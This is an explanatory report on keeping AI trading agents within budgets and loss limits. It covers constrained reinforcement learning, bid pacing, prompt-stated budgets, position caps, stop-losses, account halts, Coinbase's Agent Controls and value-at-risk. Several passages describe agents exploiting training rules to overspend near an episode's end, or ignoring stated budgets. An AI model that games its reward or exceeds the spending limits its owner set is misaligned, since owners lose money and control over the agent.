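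A small change in the budget can make a big difference to what the agent earns, however. With a budget of 80 dollars, the agent in the example can still follow the second policy and earn 1.5 points. With 79.99 dollars, it cannot risk the first purchase, so it makes only the second and earns 1 point. An owner should therefore compare a budget with the sizes of the payments the agent is likely to make.

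### Ending the episode when the money runs out

Chen and colleagues study a setting they call reinforcement learning with knapsacks, where an episode stops as soon as total cost exceeds the budget. Their examples are games in which a character runs out of energy and robots whose batteries go flat. Their policies take the remaining budget into account.

Ending the episode when the agent overspends does not necessarily keep it within budget, because the agent keeps what it earned before the episode ended. McMahan and Zhu point out that this gives the agent a reason to choose unsafe actions. In the two-purchase case, suppose the first purchase cost 80 dollars. The agent buys the second for 50, receives its point, and the episode ends. Nothing was left to buy, so the agent loses nothing when the episode ends early. The best policy is again to make both purchases, which means overspending half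 the time.

A robot stops when its battery runs out, but an agent that goes 30 dollars over budget has already spent the money. If the only penalty for overspending is that the episode ends, the agent's incentive to overspend is strongest near the end of the episode, when it has little future reward to lose. This rule is a likely cause if a trading agent's overspending clusters in the last minutes of the day.

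The developer can instead cancel the reward for the whole episode. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents pay to use tools, and any run that exceeds its budget scores zero, however good the answer. After an 80 dollar first purchase, making the second would reduce the agent's score from 1 to 0, so it stops. But an agent that has earned no reward still loses nothing by overspending. The paper calls direct training on this reward impractical, partly because a language model can phrase tool requests in so many ways. Its method leaves the model unchanged and uses a learned simulation of the tools to guide the model's choices.

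### A price for each dollar of budget

The most common training method turns the budget into a price. The developer scores each episode as

reward − λ × (cost − B),

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the price of one dollar of budget. With a fixed λ this would be the kind of penalty that turns a limit into a fee. Lagrangian training keeps adjusting the price. After each batch of episodes, the program sets

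new λ = old λ + η × (average cost − B),

or zero if the result is negative. The step size η (eta) controls how quickly the price moves. Overspending raises the price and makes the agent more careful, while underspending lowers it.

In this version of the two-purchase example, the average budget is 75 dollars and the step size is 0.00024. Each purchase costs 50 dollars on average and is worth 1 point, so the agent gains by making it only while the price is below 0.02 points per dollar.

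| Batch | Price at the start | Agent buys | Average cost | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Both | 100 dollars | +0.006 |
| 2 | 0.006 | Both | 100 dollars | +0.006 |
| 3 | 0.012 | Both | 100 dollars | +0.006 |
| 4 | 0.018 | Both | 100 dollars | +0.006 |
| 5 | 0.024 | Nothing | 0 dollars | −0.018 |

The price is then back at 0.006, and the agent repeats batches 2 to 5 indefinitely. The average cost over that cycle is exactly 75 dollars, but no single batch costs 75 dollars. This policy jumps between buying everything and buying nothing. A real policy changes more gradually, but prices and spending can still swing. Some developers reduce the swings by making the price also depend on the current overspend and how fast it is changing, a technique from industrial control.

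The method itself leads to early overspending. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which trains wireless networks to stay within energy budgets, starts every multiplier at zero and updates it at the end of each episode based on the overspending that occurred. While the multiplier is zero, the agent faces no penalty for overspending, and the multiplier rises only after the agent has gone over budget. Castellano and colleagues add that such methods typically guarantee compliance only as training continues indefinitely, with no limit on the number of violations during training.

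Even after training, the guarantee applies only to the agent's average spending. With the original budget of 100 dollars, buying both costs exactly the budget on average, so the penalty on spending would stay near zero and the agent would keep overspending in half of all episodes.

The multiplier's final value is still useful because it is the extra reward that one more dollar of budget would bring, which economists call a shadow price. *CLAUSE* (2025), a system of language-model agents that search a network of facts, uses three multipliers as shadow prices, for the links it follows, the steps it takes and the text it processes. If a trading agent's multiplier settled at 3 dollars of profit per dollar of budget, its owner would have good reason to consider a larger budget. A multiplier near zero would suggest that the budget hardly restricts the agent on average.

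### Pacing in advertising auctions

Advertisers have long used automated bidders with budgets. A website typically sells each advertising space in an auction as the page loads, and a program bids on the advertiser's behalf. If the program bids too high in the morning, it has no budget left for the afternoon.

Balseiro and Gur's *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* (2019) describes a simple method called adaptive pacing. It applies to second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For an advertisement worth v to the advertiser, the program bids

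v / (1 + m),

or whatever remains of the budget if that is less. Here m is a multiplier like λ. A dollar spent now costs the advertiser the dollar itself plus m for the lost chance to spend it later. Winning at price p is therefore worthwhile only if v is greater than (1 + m) × p, or in other words if p is below v / (1 + m). In a second-price auction, a bid of exactly that amount wins whenever the price is worth paying and loses otherwise.

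After each auction the program updates the multiplier:

new m = old m + ε × (payment − B/T),

where B/T is the budget divided by the number of auctions and ε (epsilon) is the step size. The program also keeps m between zero and a fixed maximum.

Suppose the budget is 100 dollars for 1,000 auctions, or 10 cents per auction. An advertisement is worth 60 cents, m is 0.5 and ε is 0.1 per dollar. The program bids 60 / 1.5 = 40 cents. If it wins and pays 30 cents, it has spent 20 cents more than the 10-cent target, so m rises by 0.1 × 0.20 to 0.52 and the next bid for the same advertisement is about 39.5 cents. If it loses, it pays nothing, m falls to 0.49 and the next bid is about 40.3 cents. At 30 cents per win, spending stays on target when the program wins one auction in three. Without pacing, a program that won every auction at that price would run out of money after 333 auctions.

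The cap on the last bid makes this a hard budget, while the multiplier only controls when the agent spends. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023) separates these two roles in the same way for a wider range of problems, including some where the budget can refill. Its algorithm chooses actions by price, but does nothing whenever the remaining budget is less than a single action might cost.

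A trading agent could pace its costs in much the same way. With m at 0.5, it would make a round trip that costs 5 dollars only if it expected to gain more than 7.50 dollars. *Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) uses a related method, which trains one policy to propose an action and another to decide whether the action is worth its cost. The paper extends the method to fixed budgets and to caps on the number of actions, proves that the agent stays within the budget, and tests the framework on a variant of a classic problem about dividing money between investments.

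Adaptive pacing has no strict timetable, so a run of early wins can still use a large part of the budget. An owner might want the pace itself to be a hard limit, for example 65 dollars over a trading day of six and a half hours, released at 10 dollars an hour. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) studies budgets of this kind. Blocking any action that would exceed the amount released so far keeps an ordinary budgeted algorithm within the limit, but an agent that spends 10 dollars every hour never saves enough for a good 30 dollar purchase. In the paper's simulations, an algorithm blocked in this way lost more reward to idle rounds than one that planned for the limit.

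The evidence on many paced bidders competing is encouraging but limited. According to *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023), Balseiro and Gur's update converges only under extra mathematical assumptions. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (2022) shows that even if the bidders' multipliers never converge, the total value they receive is at least half of the best possible, counting each bidder's value only up to its budget. A December 2025 revision extended the result to several other pacing algorithms.

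### Telling a language model what it has left

A language model's instructions can include a sentence stating its remaining budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues tested how well this works with two fairly small models, of 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. The simulated tasks included completing a user's request by writing code that operates several apps. The budget limited steps, tool calls or the amount of text generated, and the model saw its total and remaining budget at every turn.

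Without further training, the models often ignored the budget, or stayed within it but failed the task. Given 36 steps, the larger model solved 37 per cent of tasks in time and the smaller one 19 per cent. When the budget limited the amount of text, the larger model kept to it in fewer than half of its attempts. An owner who writes "spend no more than 100 dollars today" in a prompt therefore cannot rely on the agent to stay within that limit, although larger models may do better.

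The researchers then compared eleven training objectives, including these five. At each budget, they measured how far each objective's share of tasks solved within the budget fell below the best objective's share. The last column shows the average of these gaps.

| Treatment of overspending in training | Average shortfall, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stop the attempt at the budget | 7.56 |
| Charge a learned price that depends on how often the agent overspends | 7.46 |
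| Score −1 for any overspending | 6.00 |
| Score 0 for any overspending | 3.33 |
| Charge a learned price and a penalty for the amount | 2.92 |

Scoring overspent attempts at zero worked better than stopping attempts when the budget ran out, even though neither method rewards success after that point. Lamb and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps taken after the budget runs out, which training can make less likely only if the attempt continues.

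A score of −1 generally produced the best compliance, because it made failing within the budget better than succeeding outside it. The model also solved fewer tasks, possibly because it became too hesitant as it approached the limit. Many owners would accept that tradeoff for purchases with real money. But if an agent has to close a risky position before the end of the day, hesitation could cost more than a small overspend.

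Each budget had its own learned price, because an agent trained on the average across all budgets can overspend when its budget is tight and make up for it when the budget is generous. The trained models also adapted to budgets not used in training and to a different set of tasks.

The models adapted partly by making more tool calls per step. With a limit of 10 steps, three of the best objectives produced models that made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a limit of 32. This was sensible, and the instructions encouraged it, but it means that lowering the step limit does not reduce calls by the same proportion. A trading agent with a cap on its number of orders could likewise learn to place larger ones.

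No objective produced perfect compliance in every setting. The task was also easier than trading in one respect, because each step uses exactly one unit of a step budget, while an order's cost depends on the market. The results support training an agent to use its budget better and using a program outside the agent to enforce the limit.

### Limits while the agent is still learning

A policy that stays within its budget after training may have exceeded it thousands of times during training. In a simulator, this overspending costs no real money. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* switches off its budget check during training so that the agent can learn from overspending. Once the agent is deployed, the check blocks any action that would exceed the remaining budget, which guarantees that every episode stays within its limit regardless of the training method.

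An agent that learns by trading with real money, without knowing in advance which actions are costly, has to try some of them to find out. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, consider it next to impossible to avoid all budget violations in this case. They propose starting with a very strict budget and raising it gradually, with a controller that lowers it again if costs run too high. An agent with an eventual budget of 100 dollars might start with 20, so that overspending by 30 dollars early on would bring its total to 50, still within the eventual budget. Their experiments suggest that this reduces violations during training but doesn't eliminate them.

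*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for every version of the policy during training to meet the expectation constraint with a chosen level of confidence, so the owner could stop training at any moment and use the latest version. "Anytime" means something different here than in McMahan and Zhu's work. Any version may still go over budget in a single episode.

Another approach is to limit how fast violations accumulate. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, September 2026) presents a method for agents that run continuously without resets. It adds the total overspending so far to the agent's state, and the penalty for further overspending rises with that total, up to a maximum. With high probability, total overspending after T steps grows roughly in proportion to the square root of T. If it were 100 dollars after 10,000 steps,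 it would be about 1,000 dollars after a million, even though the average per step would have fallen from 1 cent to a tenth of a cent. Steps under the limit also offset steps over it in this total. The method assumes that the agent knows the cost of each action in advance, which a trader usually does not.

An owner can instead set one budget for the entire training run. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) does this, and keeps a safety margin by having the agent skip a small share of episodes at random. Suppose an agent faces the two purchases 1,000 times with a total budget of 100,000 dollars. If it always buys both, it has roughly an even chance of exceeding the budget. Skipping 3 per cent of episodes lowers the expected total to 97,000 dollars and the chance of exceeding the budget to well below 1 per cent. Almost half of the episodes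 still cost 130 dollars, so an owner who also needs a daily limit has to enforce it separately.

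## Position caps, stop-losses and halts: the largest loss each allows

An agent that keeps its trading costs under 100 dollars a day can still lose most of its account, because a spending budget doesn't count falls in the price of what the agent already owns. Position caps limit such losses in advance by restricting how much the agent may hold. Stop-losses and halts act once a loss has begun. The largest loss any of these rules allows depends on an assumption about how prices move, and an owner who sets a limit in an app rarely sees it stated.

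### Caps on size

The owner of the 10,000 dollar account in the running example could set any of the caps below. The third column gives the loss if the shares become worthless and the assumption in the last column is true.

| Cap | Setting | Largest loss | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single position | 5,000 dollars in any one share | 5,000 dollars | The agent buys once, without borrowing |
| Concentration | 6,000 dollars in any one industry | 6,000 dollars | Only that industry collapses, and the agent buys once |
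| Gross exposure | Long plus short positions of at most 10,000 dollars | 10,000 dollars | The agent has no short positions |
| Net exposure | Long minus short positions of at most 2,000 dollars | No limit | None |
| Leverage | Gross exposure of at most twice the account | 20,000 dollars | The agent has no short positions, and the broker does not sell in time |

Shares in a large company rarely become worthless in a day, so many owners will prefer to assume a smaller fall. If no share can fall by more than 30 per cent before the agent sells, the single-position cap limits the loss to 1,500 dollars. The loss can exceed that amount if a share falls further before the sale.

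Gross exposure adds long and short positions together, while net exposure subtracts one from the other. If an agent buys 5,000 dollars of one oil company's shares and shorts 5,000 dollars of another's, its gross exposure is 10,000 dollars and its net exposure is zero. If both shares fall by 10 per cent, the agent loses 500 dollars on the first and gains 500 on the second. But if the first falls by 20 per cent while the second rises by 20 per cent, it loses 2,000 dollars. With only a net cap, and a broker willing to lend enough, the agent could hold 20,000 dollars on each side and lose 8,000 from the same price moves. A net cap helps against moves that affect every position alike, but the agent needs a gross cap as well.

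An account can exceed a leverage cap without the agent placing an order. Suppose the agent holds 20,000 dollars of shares, half of them bought with borrowed money. After a 10 per cent fall, the shares are worth 18,000 dollars, the owner's equity is 8,000, and leverage has risen from 2 to 2.25. To get back to 2, the agent has to sell 2,000 dollars of shares at the lower price. A pre-trade check cannot catch this, so a program also has to revalue the account as prices change. If the shares fell by more than half before anyone sold them, the sale would not raise enough to repay the broker, and the owner would owe the difference.

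Concentration caps limit the combined value of related holdings. Without such a cap, the agent could put 5,000 dollars into each of two oil companies and lose heavily on both from a single piece of news. Deciding which holdings are related is hard. A program can easily check industry labels, but an airline and a hotel chain have different labels even though both depend on tourism.

A cap on each trade is weaker than any of these. *FinPos* (Liu and Dang, 2025) describes a trading system in which one language-model agent decides whether to buy or sell and another decides how much. The system caps each trade using an estimate of the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. But positions carry over from day to day, so a series of permitted purchases can build a holding much larger than any one of them.

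### Positions that can lose more than they cost

A cap on position size limits the loss only if the position can't lose more than the amount the cap measures. Options often don't meet this condition. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell shares, usually 100, at a fixed price (the strike) until an expiry date. The seller receives a payment (the premium) and has to buy the shares at the strike if the buyer uses that right.

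*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes an agent that sells a put with a strike of 100 dollars and buys one with a strike of 95 dollars and the same expiry. The agent keeps a net premium of 1 dollar a share, or 100 dollars on 100 shares. If the share ends at 90 dollars, the agent has to buy at 100 but can sell at 95, so it loses 5 dollars a share less the 1 dollar premium, or 400 dollars in all. Without the bought put, the loss would keep growing as the share price fell further.

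| Share price at expiry | Result with both puts | Result without the bought put |
|---|---|---|
| 102 dollars | +100 dollars | +100 dollars |
| 97 dollars | −200 dollars | −200 dollars |
| 95 dollars | −400 dollars | −400 dollars |
| 90 dollars | −400 dollars | −900 dollars |
| 50 dollars | −400 dollars | −4,900 dollars |
| 0 dollars | −400 dollars | −9,900 dollars |

The figure of 9,900 dollars is slightly too high, because an agent that skipped the second put would also save the money it cost. The possible loss without that put is still about 25 times larger, although the agent's view of the share is the same in both cases.

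The usual measures of size work badly here. A cap on cash spent would count both positions as zero, since both bring money in. A cap on gross exposure is worse, because it can block the safer position and allow the riskier one. If the share trades at 102 dollars, the safer position's two contracts, on 100 shares each, control 20,400 dollars of shares, while the riskier position's single contract controls 10,200. A gross cap of 15,000 dollars would therefore block only the safer position.

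A better check computes the most that the whole account could lose after the order and compares that amount with the cap. Under a cap of 5,000 dollars, the agent could hold twelve of the paired positions, which could lose at most 4,800 dollars, but it could not hold an uncovered put on this share. Wang and Saxena recommend this kind of check and found it in only 4 of the 22 order-placing systems they examined. An uncovered call has no largest loss, because the seller has to deliver shares at a fixed price however high the market goes, so the program has to refuse the order. Wang and Saxena cite a fund that sold uncovered natural gas options. In 2018, after the price of gas jumped 18 per cent, the fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might owe more.

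The 400 dollar figure holds only while both puts are in force. Suppose the share ends at 97 dollars on a Friday. The buyer of the 100 dollar put uses it, so the agent pays 10,000 dollars for 100 shares, while its own 95 dollar put expires worthless. If the shares open at 80 dollars on Monday, the agent has lost 1,900 dollars after the premium. To keep the loss within 400 dollars, it has to close both positions before they expire.

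### Losses that add up

If a position cap applies to market value, an agent can lose more than the cap by buying again as the price falls. Suppose the agent, under the 5,000 dollar cap, buys 5,000 dollars of one company's shares, and the price halves. The holding is now worth 2,500 dollars, so the agent may buy another 2,500. The price halves again, and the agent spends its last 2,500 dollars. If the company then fails, the agent has lost all 10,000 dollars, although its position was never worth more than 5,000.

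A cap on the cost of a holding prevents this kind of topping up. But the agent can still sell after the first fall, which resets the cost of its holding to zero, and then spend 5,000 dollars on the same share again. By the time the company failed, the agent would have lost 7,500 dollars in total.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six language models 10,000 dollars each in real money to trade on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, for 57 days from 12 January to 9 March 2026. A Kalshi contract pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a buyer can lose only what the contract cost. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and the state of its account, and could search the web, consult its notes and trade in markets from a fixed list of 29 series. No person could override the models' trades. The models could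 not borrow, and a separate program blocked any trade that the account could not pay for or that would have put more than 15 per cent of the account's value into one market.

At the start, the cap allowed a loss of 1,500 dollars per market. It did not limit the total loss, since seven markets were enough to use up the whole account. If a model lost the full 15 per cent of its remaining balance in one market after another, it would have 4,437 dollars left after five losses and 1,969 after ten.

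| Model | Trades | Return | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 16.3% |
| Grok 4.20 checkpoint | 424 | −20.0% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 664 | −30.5% | 30.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 129 | −30.8% | 30.8% |

GPT-5.2's reported drawdown looks too low, because an account that starts at 10,000 dollars and ends 20.5 per cent lower has a drawdown of at least 20.5 per cent. The records may have begun after an early loss.

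Most of the damage came from many small losses. GPT-5.2 never lost more than 124 dollars when a market settled, yet its account shrank by 2,050 dollars. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of about 3 dollars on each of its 886 trades. Part of this was the cost of trading, since the gap between buying and selling prices in prediction markets is often 2 to 5 cents. A model that buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 immediately loses 4 per cent of what it spent, and a cap on position size does not prevent the same loss in the next cycle.

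The cap applied to each market separately, so it did not count related positions together. Grok 4.20's account had reached 11,555 dollars on 6 February, after 17 days of correct predictions. On 11 February it fell from 10,196 to 9,279 dollars, or 9 per cent, in under five and a half hours, when several related positions settled against it at the same time. Zhang and colleagues plan to add checks on correlation.

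The study cannot show whether the cap helped, because every model traded under it. No account went to zero, but that might also have been true without a cap. The largest loss on any settled market was 928 dollars, well below what the cap allowed, which suggests that the cap may seldom have forced a model to trade less. The cap could also have cost the models money. Zhang and colleagues mention a contract priced at 60 cents on an event with a 90 per cent chance, where a model with an accurate estimate of the odds would have reason to buy more than the cap permits. Since all six models lost money, larger positions would probably have increased the average loss, but that is a guess. Testing this would require running the same model in several accounts with different caps and at least one account without any.

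The six models also traded on Polymarket, another prediction market, with the same 15 per cent cap. Their average loss there between 9 February and 9 March was 1.1 per cent. They traded much less (one of them not at all) and chose their own markets, so we can conclude little about the cap except that very different losses are possible under it. Weather contracts made up 71 to 97 per cent of each model's settled positions on Kalshi, which is another reason not to treat the losses there as typical of trading agents. Four newer models traded simulated money in a three-day trial, with results between −4.1 and +1.2 per cent on Kalshi and between −10.1 and +6.0 per cent on Polymarket, but the trial was too short for these results to mean much.

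### Stop-losses and price gaps

A stop-loss is an instruction to sell a holding once its price falls to a set level, the stop price. The broker then normally sends a market order. Suppose the agent buys 100 shares at 50 dollars and sets a stop price of 47. If the price slides down a cent or two at a time, the shares might sell at 46.98, for a loss of 302 dollars. If the company announces bad news overnight and the shares open at 35 dollars, no trade takes place at 47, so the agent's shares sell at about 35, for a loss of about 1,500 dollars.

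The loss is

number of shares × (purchase price − stop price + gap),

where the gap is the difference between the stop price and the price the agent actually gets. The owner chooses the stop price, but the market determines the gap. With no premise about the gap, a stop-loss allows the same 5,000 dollar loss as the position cap. If the gap is at most 5 dollars, the loss is at most 800 dollars.

A stop-limit order sets a lowest acceptable price, say 46 dollars, so the shares cannot be sold at 35. But if the price falls past 46 before the order fills, the agent is left holding the shares when it most needs to sell. A short position needs a stop-loss that buys the shares back when the price rises, and there is no upper limit on how far above the stop price the agent may have to buy.

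Selling everything before the market closes avoids overnight gaps, though prices can also jump during the day. Event contracts jump by design, so one that trades at 40 cents shortly before the result can go straight to zero, with no chance to sell at a price in between.

To exit a position, an agent also needs an open market and a willing buyer. Coinbase's guide for agents says that market orders for shares work only in regular hours. Before and after those hours, the agent has to use limit orders for whole shares, and the guide warns against assuming that a rejected market order will wait for the next opening. On Kalshi, the models in *Prediction Arena* often could not buy or sell at their price because nobody would take the other side of the trade.

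Those models also couldn't leave a stop-loss order at the exchange, so they could react to a falling price only in their next cycle, up to 45 minutes later. Any agent whose stop-loss exists only in its instructions must also wait for its next cycle, and if its program crashes, it has no stop-loss. An order already placed with the broker stays active even if the agent stops running.

Even a perfect stop-loss limits the loss on only one purchase. If the agent buys 100 shares at 50 dollars and sells them at 47, it loses 300 dollars, and if it does this ten times, it loses 3,000. A limit on the day's losses therefore has to apply to the whole account.

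### Halts on the whole account

The halt in the running case stops new orders once the account is 300 dollars below its opening value, so at 9,700 dollars on the first day. A drawdown halt measures the fall from the account's highest point. If the account rises to 10,600 dollars that morning, a 3 per cent drawdown halt stops new orders at 10,282 dollars, while the account is still up for the day. The halt based on the opening value would let the account fall to 9,700 dollars, 900 dollars below its peak.

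Both rules allow further losses if they reset every morning. An agent that loses 300 dollars a day for 20 trading days loses 6,000 dollars in total. A halt based on the day's loss may also never trigger. Claude Opus 4.5's largest one-day loss was 2.64 per cent, so a daily halt at 3 per cent would never have stopped it, even though its account lost a quarter of its value in eight weeks.

A drawdown halt that does not reset its peak each day closes this gap. Set at 10 per cent, it would have stopped all six models in *Prediction Arena*, including Grok 4.20 at around 10,400 dollars, before its bad session on 11 February. But this is hindsight, and any halt looks good in a study where every account kept losing. A halt would also have made an agent that was about to recover miss the recovery.

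The owner must also decide what happens to the peak when trading restarts. If it stays at 10,000 dollars and the account holds 9,000, any further loss triggers a 10 per cent halt again. Lowering it to 9,000 lets the agent lose another 900 dollars, so it is probably best to treat a restart with a lower peak as a decision to risk more money.

Whatever the threshold, the final loss has two further parts:

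loss = threshold + fall before the program checks + later losses on open positions.

Frequent checks reduce the middle term, except when the price jumps. The last term depends on what the halt does with positions the agent already holds, and it can be the largest of the three.

### Coinbase's Agent Controls

When Coinbase launched its service for agents in June 2026, it promised that customers would "soon" be able to set a maximum trade size and other rules. Agent Controls followed on 11 November. According to The Paypers, they run on Coinbase's servers and customers change them through their own login, so an agent can't raise its own limits. The first three controls let customers cap each trade, for instance at 100 dollars, cap the total an agent trades in 24 hours, and set an auto-stop that ends trading after a percentage loss. A fourth, not yet available when the others launched, will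 let customers choose which kinds of product an agent may trade.

Coinbase's two trading caps apply only if the customer sets them, according to its documentation. The 24-hour cap uses a rolling window, so the agent can't use one full allowance just before midnight and another just after. Coinbase values each order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so a market order can end up costing more than the cap. When a cap applies, Coinbase refuses any order it can't value, but it always lets the agent cancel an order.

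Neither cap limits the size of a position. With a 24-hour limit of 5,000 dollars, the agent in the running case could buy 5,000 dollars of bitcoin on Monday and another 5,000 on Tuesday evening, which would put its whole account in one asset. For purchases paid in full, the 24-hour limit does restrict how much new money the agent can put at risk in a day. But Coinbase also offers futures, whose losses can exceed the money a trader has put up, and customers who allow them need to limit leverage separately. The documentation advises agents to check the predicted liquidation price before they order US futures. At that price, the position would no longer have enough money behind it and would face a forced sale, so an owner's own halt should trigger well before the market reaches it.

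The caps do not apply to closing a position or to stop-loss orders attached to a purchase. This exemption is sensible because an agent that has used up its allowance could otherwise be unable to exit a position. However, Coinbase's guide tells agents not to assume that they can attach stop-loss orders to international dated futures.

Auto-stop is harder to assess. The Paypers gives the example of a 5 per cent threshold and reports that, once the threshold is reached, the agent places no trades until the customer turns trading back on. PYMNTS quotes similar wording from the company. Neither account mentions any sale of the agent's holdings, so open positions probably stay open. Neither specifies whether the 5 per cent is measured from the day's opening value, the account's peak or the amount the customer deposited, and Coinbase's documentation does not cover auto-stop.

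On that reading, auto-stop does not cap the loss at 5 per cent. If the agent holds 10,000 dollars of bitcoin and the price falls by 5 per cent, trading stops with the account at 9,500 dollars. If bitcoin then falls another 20 per cent overnight, the account drops to 7,600 dollars, and the agent may be unable to sell, so the customer has to notice and act.

### What to do with open positions

A halt can freeze the account, sell everything, or allow only orders that reduce risk. Suppose the agent in the running case holds 5,000 dollars in cash and 100 shares bought at 50 dollars each. The halt triggers when the price falls to 47 dollars, and any shares sold then bring 46.90 dollars each. The table shows the account's total gain or loss for the day if the shares later fall to 40 dollars or recover to 52.

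| After the halt | Shares end at 40 dollars | Shares end at 52 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | −1,000 dollars | +200 dollars |
| Sell everything | −310 dollars | −310 dollars |
| Reduce only, and the agent sells half | −655 dollars | −55 dollars |

Freezing the agent's positions is simple, and it avoids a hasty sale if a wrong price triggered the halt. For shares the agent has paid for in full, the worst result is that they become worthless. A freeze is dangerous with short positions or borrowed money, because the loss can grow past the value of the account while the agent, the only trader managing the position, is not allowed to act.

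Of the three choices, only selling everything is meant to keep the loss near the threshold, and it works only if there are buyers at a reasonable price. The man who received the Lobstar Wilde tokens reportedly got less than a tenth of their paper value when he sold them. In a market that thin, an automatic sale could cost far more than the loss that triggered it. A program can sell in stages and set a minimum price, but then part of the position may go unsold.

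An agent allowed to place only risk-reducing orders can still use what it knows about its positions, but it can't make new bets. For a single stock, the rule is simple: the agent may sell up to the number of shares it holds, or buy back up to the number it has sold short. When positions protect each other, checking them one by one can fail badly. An agent with the pair of puts described earlier could sell the 95 dollar put, which counts as closing a position, and raise its largest possible loss from 400 dollars to about 9,900 dollars. The program therefore has to compare the whole account's largest possible loss before and after each order. The agent may also choose to do nothing, so an owner who doesn't want to rely on it can set a deadline, perhaps half an hour, after which the program sells whatever is left.

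Coinbase's documentation is unclear about whether an agent with a limit of zero can still close positions. A zero limit "pauses all agent orders", but the limits do not apply to closing a position. If that exemption holds at zero, the setting works as a reduce-only mode; otherwise, it is a freeze. A customer can find out by testing it with a very small position.

All three choices need a separate rule for orders that are already waiting, because a halt that blocks only new orders leaves them active. In the earlier budget example, a falling market could fill the twenty waiting purchases and add 2,000 dollars of shares to the account after the owner believes the agent has stopped. The program should cancel the waiting purchases and keep the stop-loss orders, unless it is about to sell the holdings itself. In that case it should cancel the stop-losses too, because selling the same shares twice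 would leave the account with a short position.

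## Value-at-risk and expected shortfall: what they measure when the trader is an agent

A halt on trading after a 300 dollar loss takes effect only once the account has lost the money, and a 5,000 dollar position cap is the same for a steady utility company as for a volatile biotech firm. Value-at-risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) estimate in advance how much the agent's holdings could lose on a bad day. Both rise with volatility, so a limit on either allows a smaller position in a more volatile share.

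A cap on leverage does not adjust for volatility. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months of trading by two groups of language-model agents. A slider fixed their leverage while volatility varied by a factor of 5.7, so two positions with the same leverage could differ in risk by about the same factor.

### Definitions

Let L be the loss over a chosen period, with a gain counted as a negative loss. At a confidence level of 99 per cent,

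VaR = the smallest amount x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1%

ES = the average of L over the worst 1% of cases.

Suppose the agent in the running case has put all 10,000 dollars into shares with a daily volatility of 2 per cent. Volatility here is the standard deviation of daily returns, so one standard deviation is 200 dollars. If returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero,

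VaR = 2.326 × 200 = 465 dollars

ES = 2.665 × 200 = 533 dollars.

A normal variable falls more than 2.326 standard deviations below its average 1 per cent of the time, and in those cases it is 2.665 standard deviations below on average. The agent can therefore be expected to lose more than 465 dollars on about one day in a hundred, and about 533 dollars on average when it does, though its loss on any one day could exceed both figures.

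This holding breaks the owner's VaR limit of 250 dollars. A pre-trade check that rejected any order taking the estimate above 250 dollars would let the agent hold at most about 5,370 dollars of these shares, or about 2,690 dollars of shares twice as volatile.

### Three ways to estimate them

The formula used above is quick and needs only the volatility, but it assumes that returns follow a normal distribution, and real returns include more extreme days than that distribution predicts. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning in general, found that assuming a normal tail underestimated risk in its experiments.

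Historical simulation applies past returns to today's holdings. Suppose a program does this for the last 500 trading days and the six largest losses are 760, 590, 520, 490, 470 and 450 dollars. Losses exceed 450 dollars on five of the 500 days, or 1 per cent, so VaR is 450 dollars. ES is the average of those five losses, 566 dollars. If the worst loss had been 1,500 dollars instead of 760, VaR would still be 450 dollars but ES would rise to 714.

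Monte Carlo simulation generates returns from a mathematical model. A program might create 100,000 possible days, revalue the holdings on each and average the worst 1,000 losses. This works well for options, whose value does not move in proportion to the share price, but the result is accurate only if the model is. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* allows banks to use any of the three methods. The Committee is an international forum of banking supervisors, and its standards help determine how much capital banks must hold against trading losses.

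ES can also be written as a minimum, which helps when a developer wants to train an agent on it:

ES = the minimum over v of [ v + (average excess of the loss over v) / 0.01 ].

With v = 450 in the 500-day example, the five largest losses exceed v by a total of 580 dollars, an average of 1.16 dollars per day over the 500 days. Dividing by 0.01 gives 116, and adding 450 gives 566, as before. No other v gives a lower result. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form to penalize an agent for risk at each step. A training program can adjust v as it adjusts the policy, so it doesn't have to re-sort all the outcomes after each change. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (2026), which applies ES to cryptocurrency trading, builds on a method that tracks a number close to VaR for this purpose.

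### Longer and shorter periods

A common way to convert a one-day VaR to another period is

VaR over T days = √T × one-day VaR.

For the running case this gives 465 × √10, or about 1,471 dollars over ten days. A trading day of six and a half hours contains 13 half-hours, so the half-hour figure is 465 / √13, or about 129 dollars, if the 2 per cent volatility all arises while the market is open.

The rule uses a square root because gains and losses partly cancel out. It assumes that returns average zero, that each is independent of the last, and that volatility and holdings stay the same. If losing days tend to follow losing days, it gives too low a number. The Basel Committee requires banks to calculate their basic ten-day ES from price changes measured directly over ten days, rather than by scaling up a shorter-period ES, although the ten-day periods may overlap. Banks then scale the result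 up, to as much as 120 days, for risks that take longer to sell or hedge.

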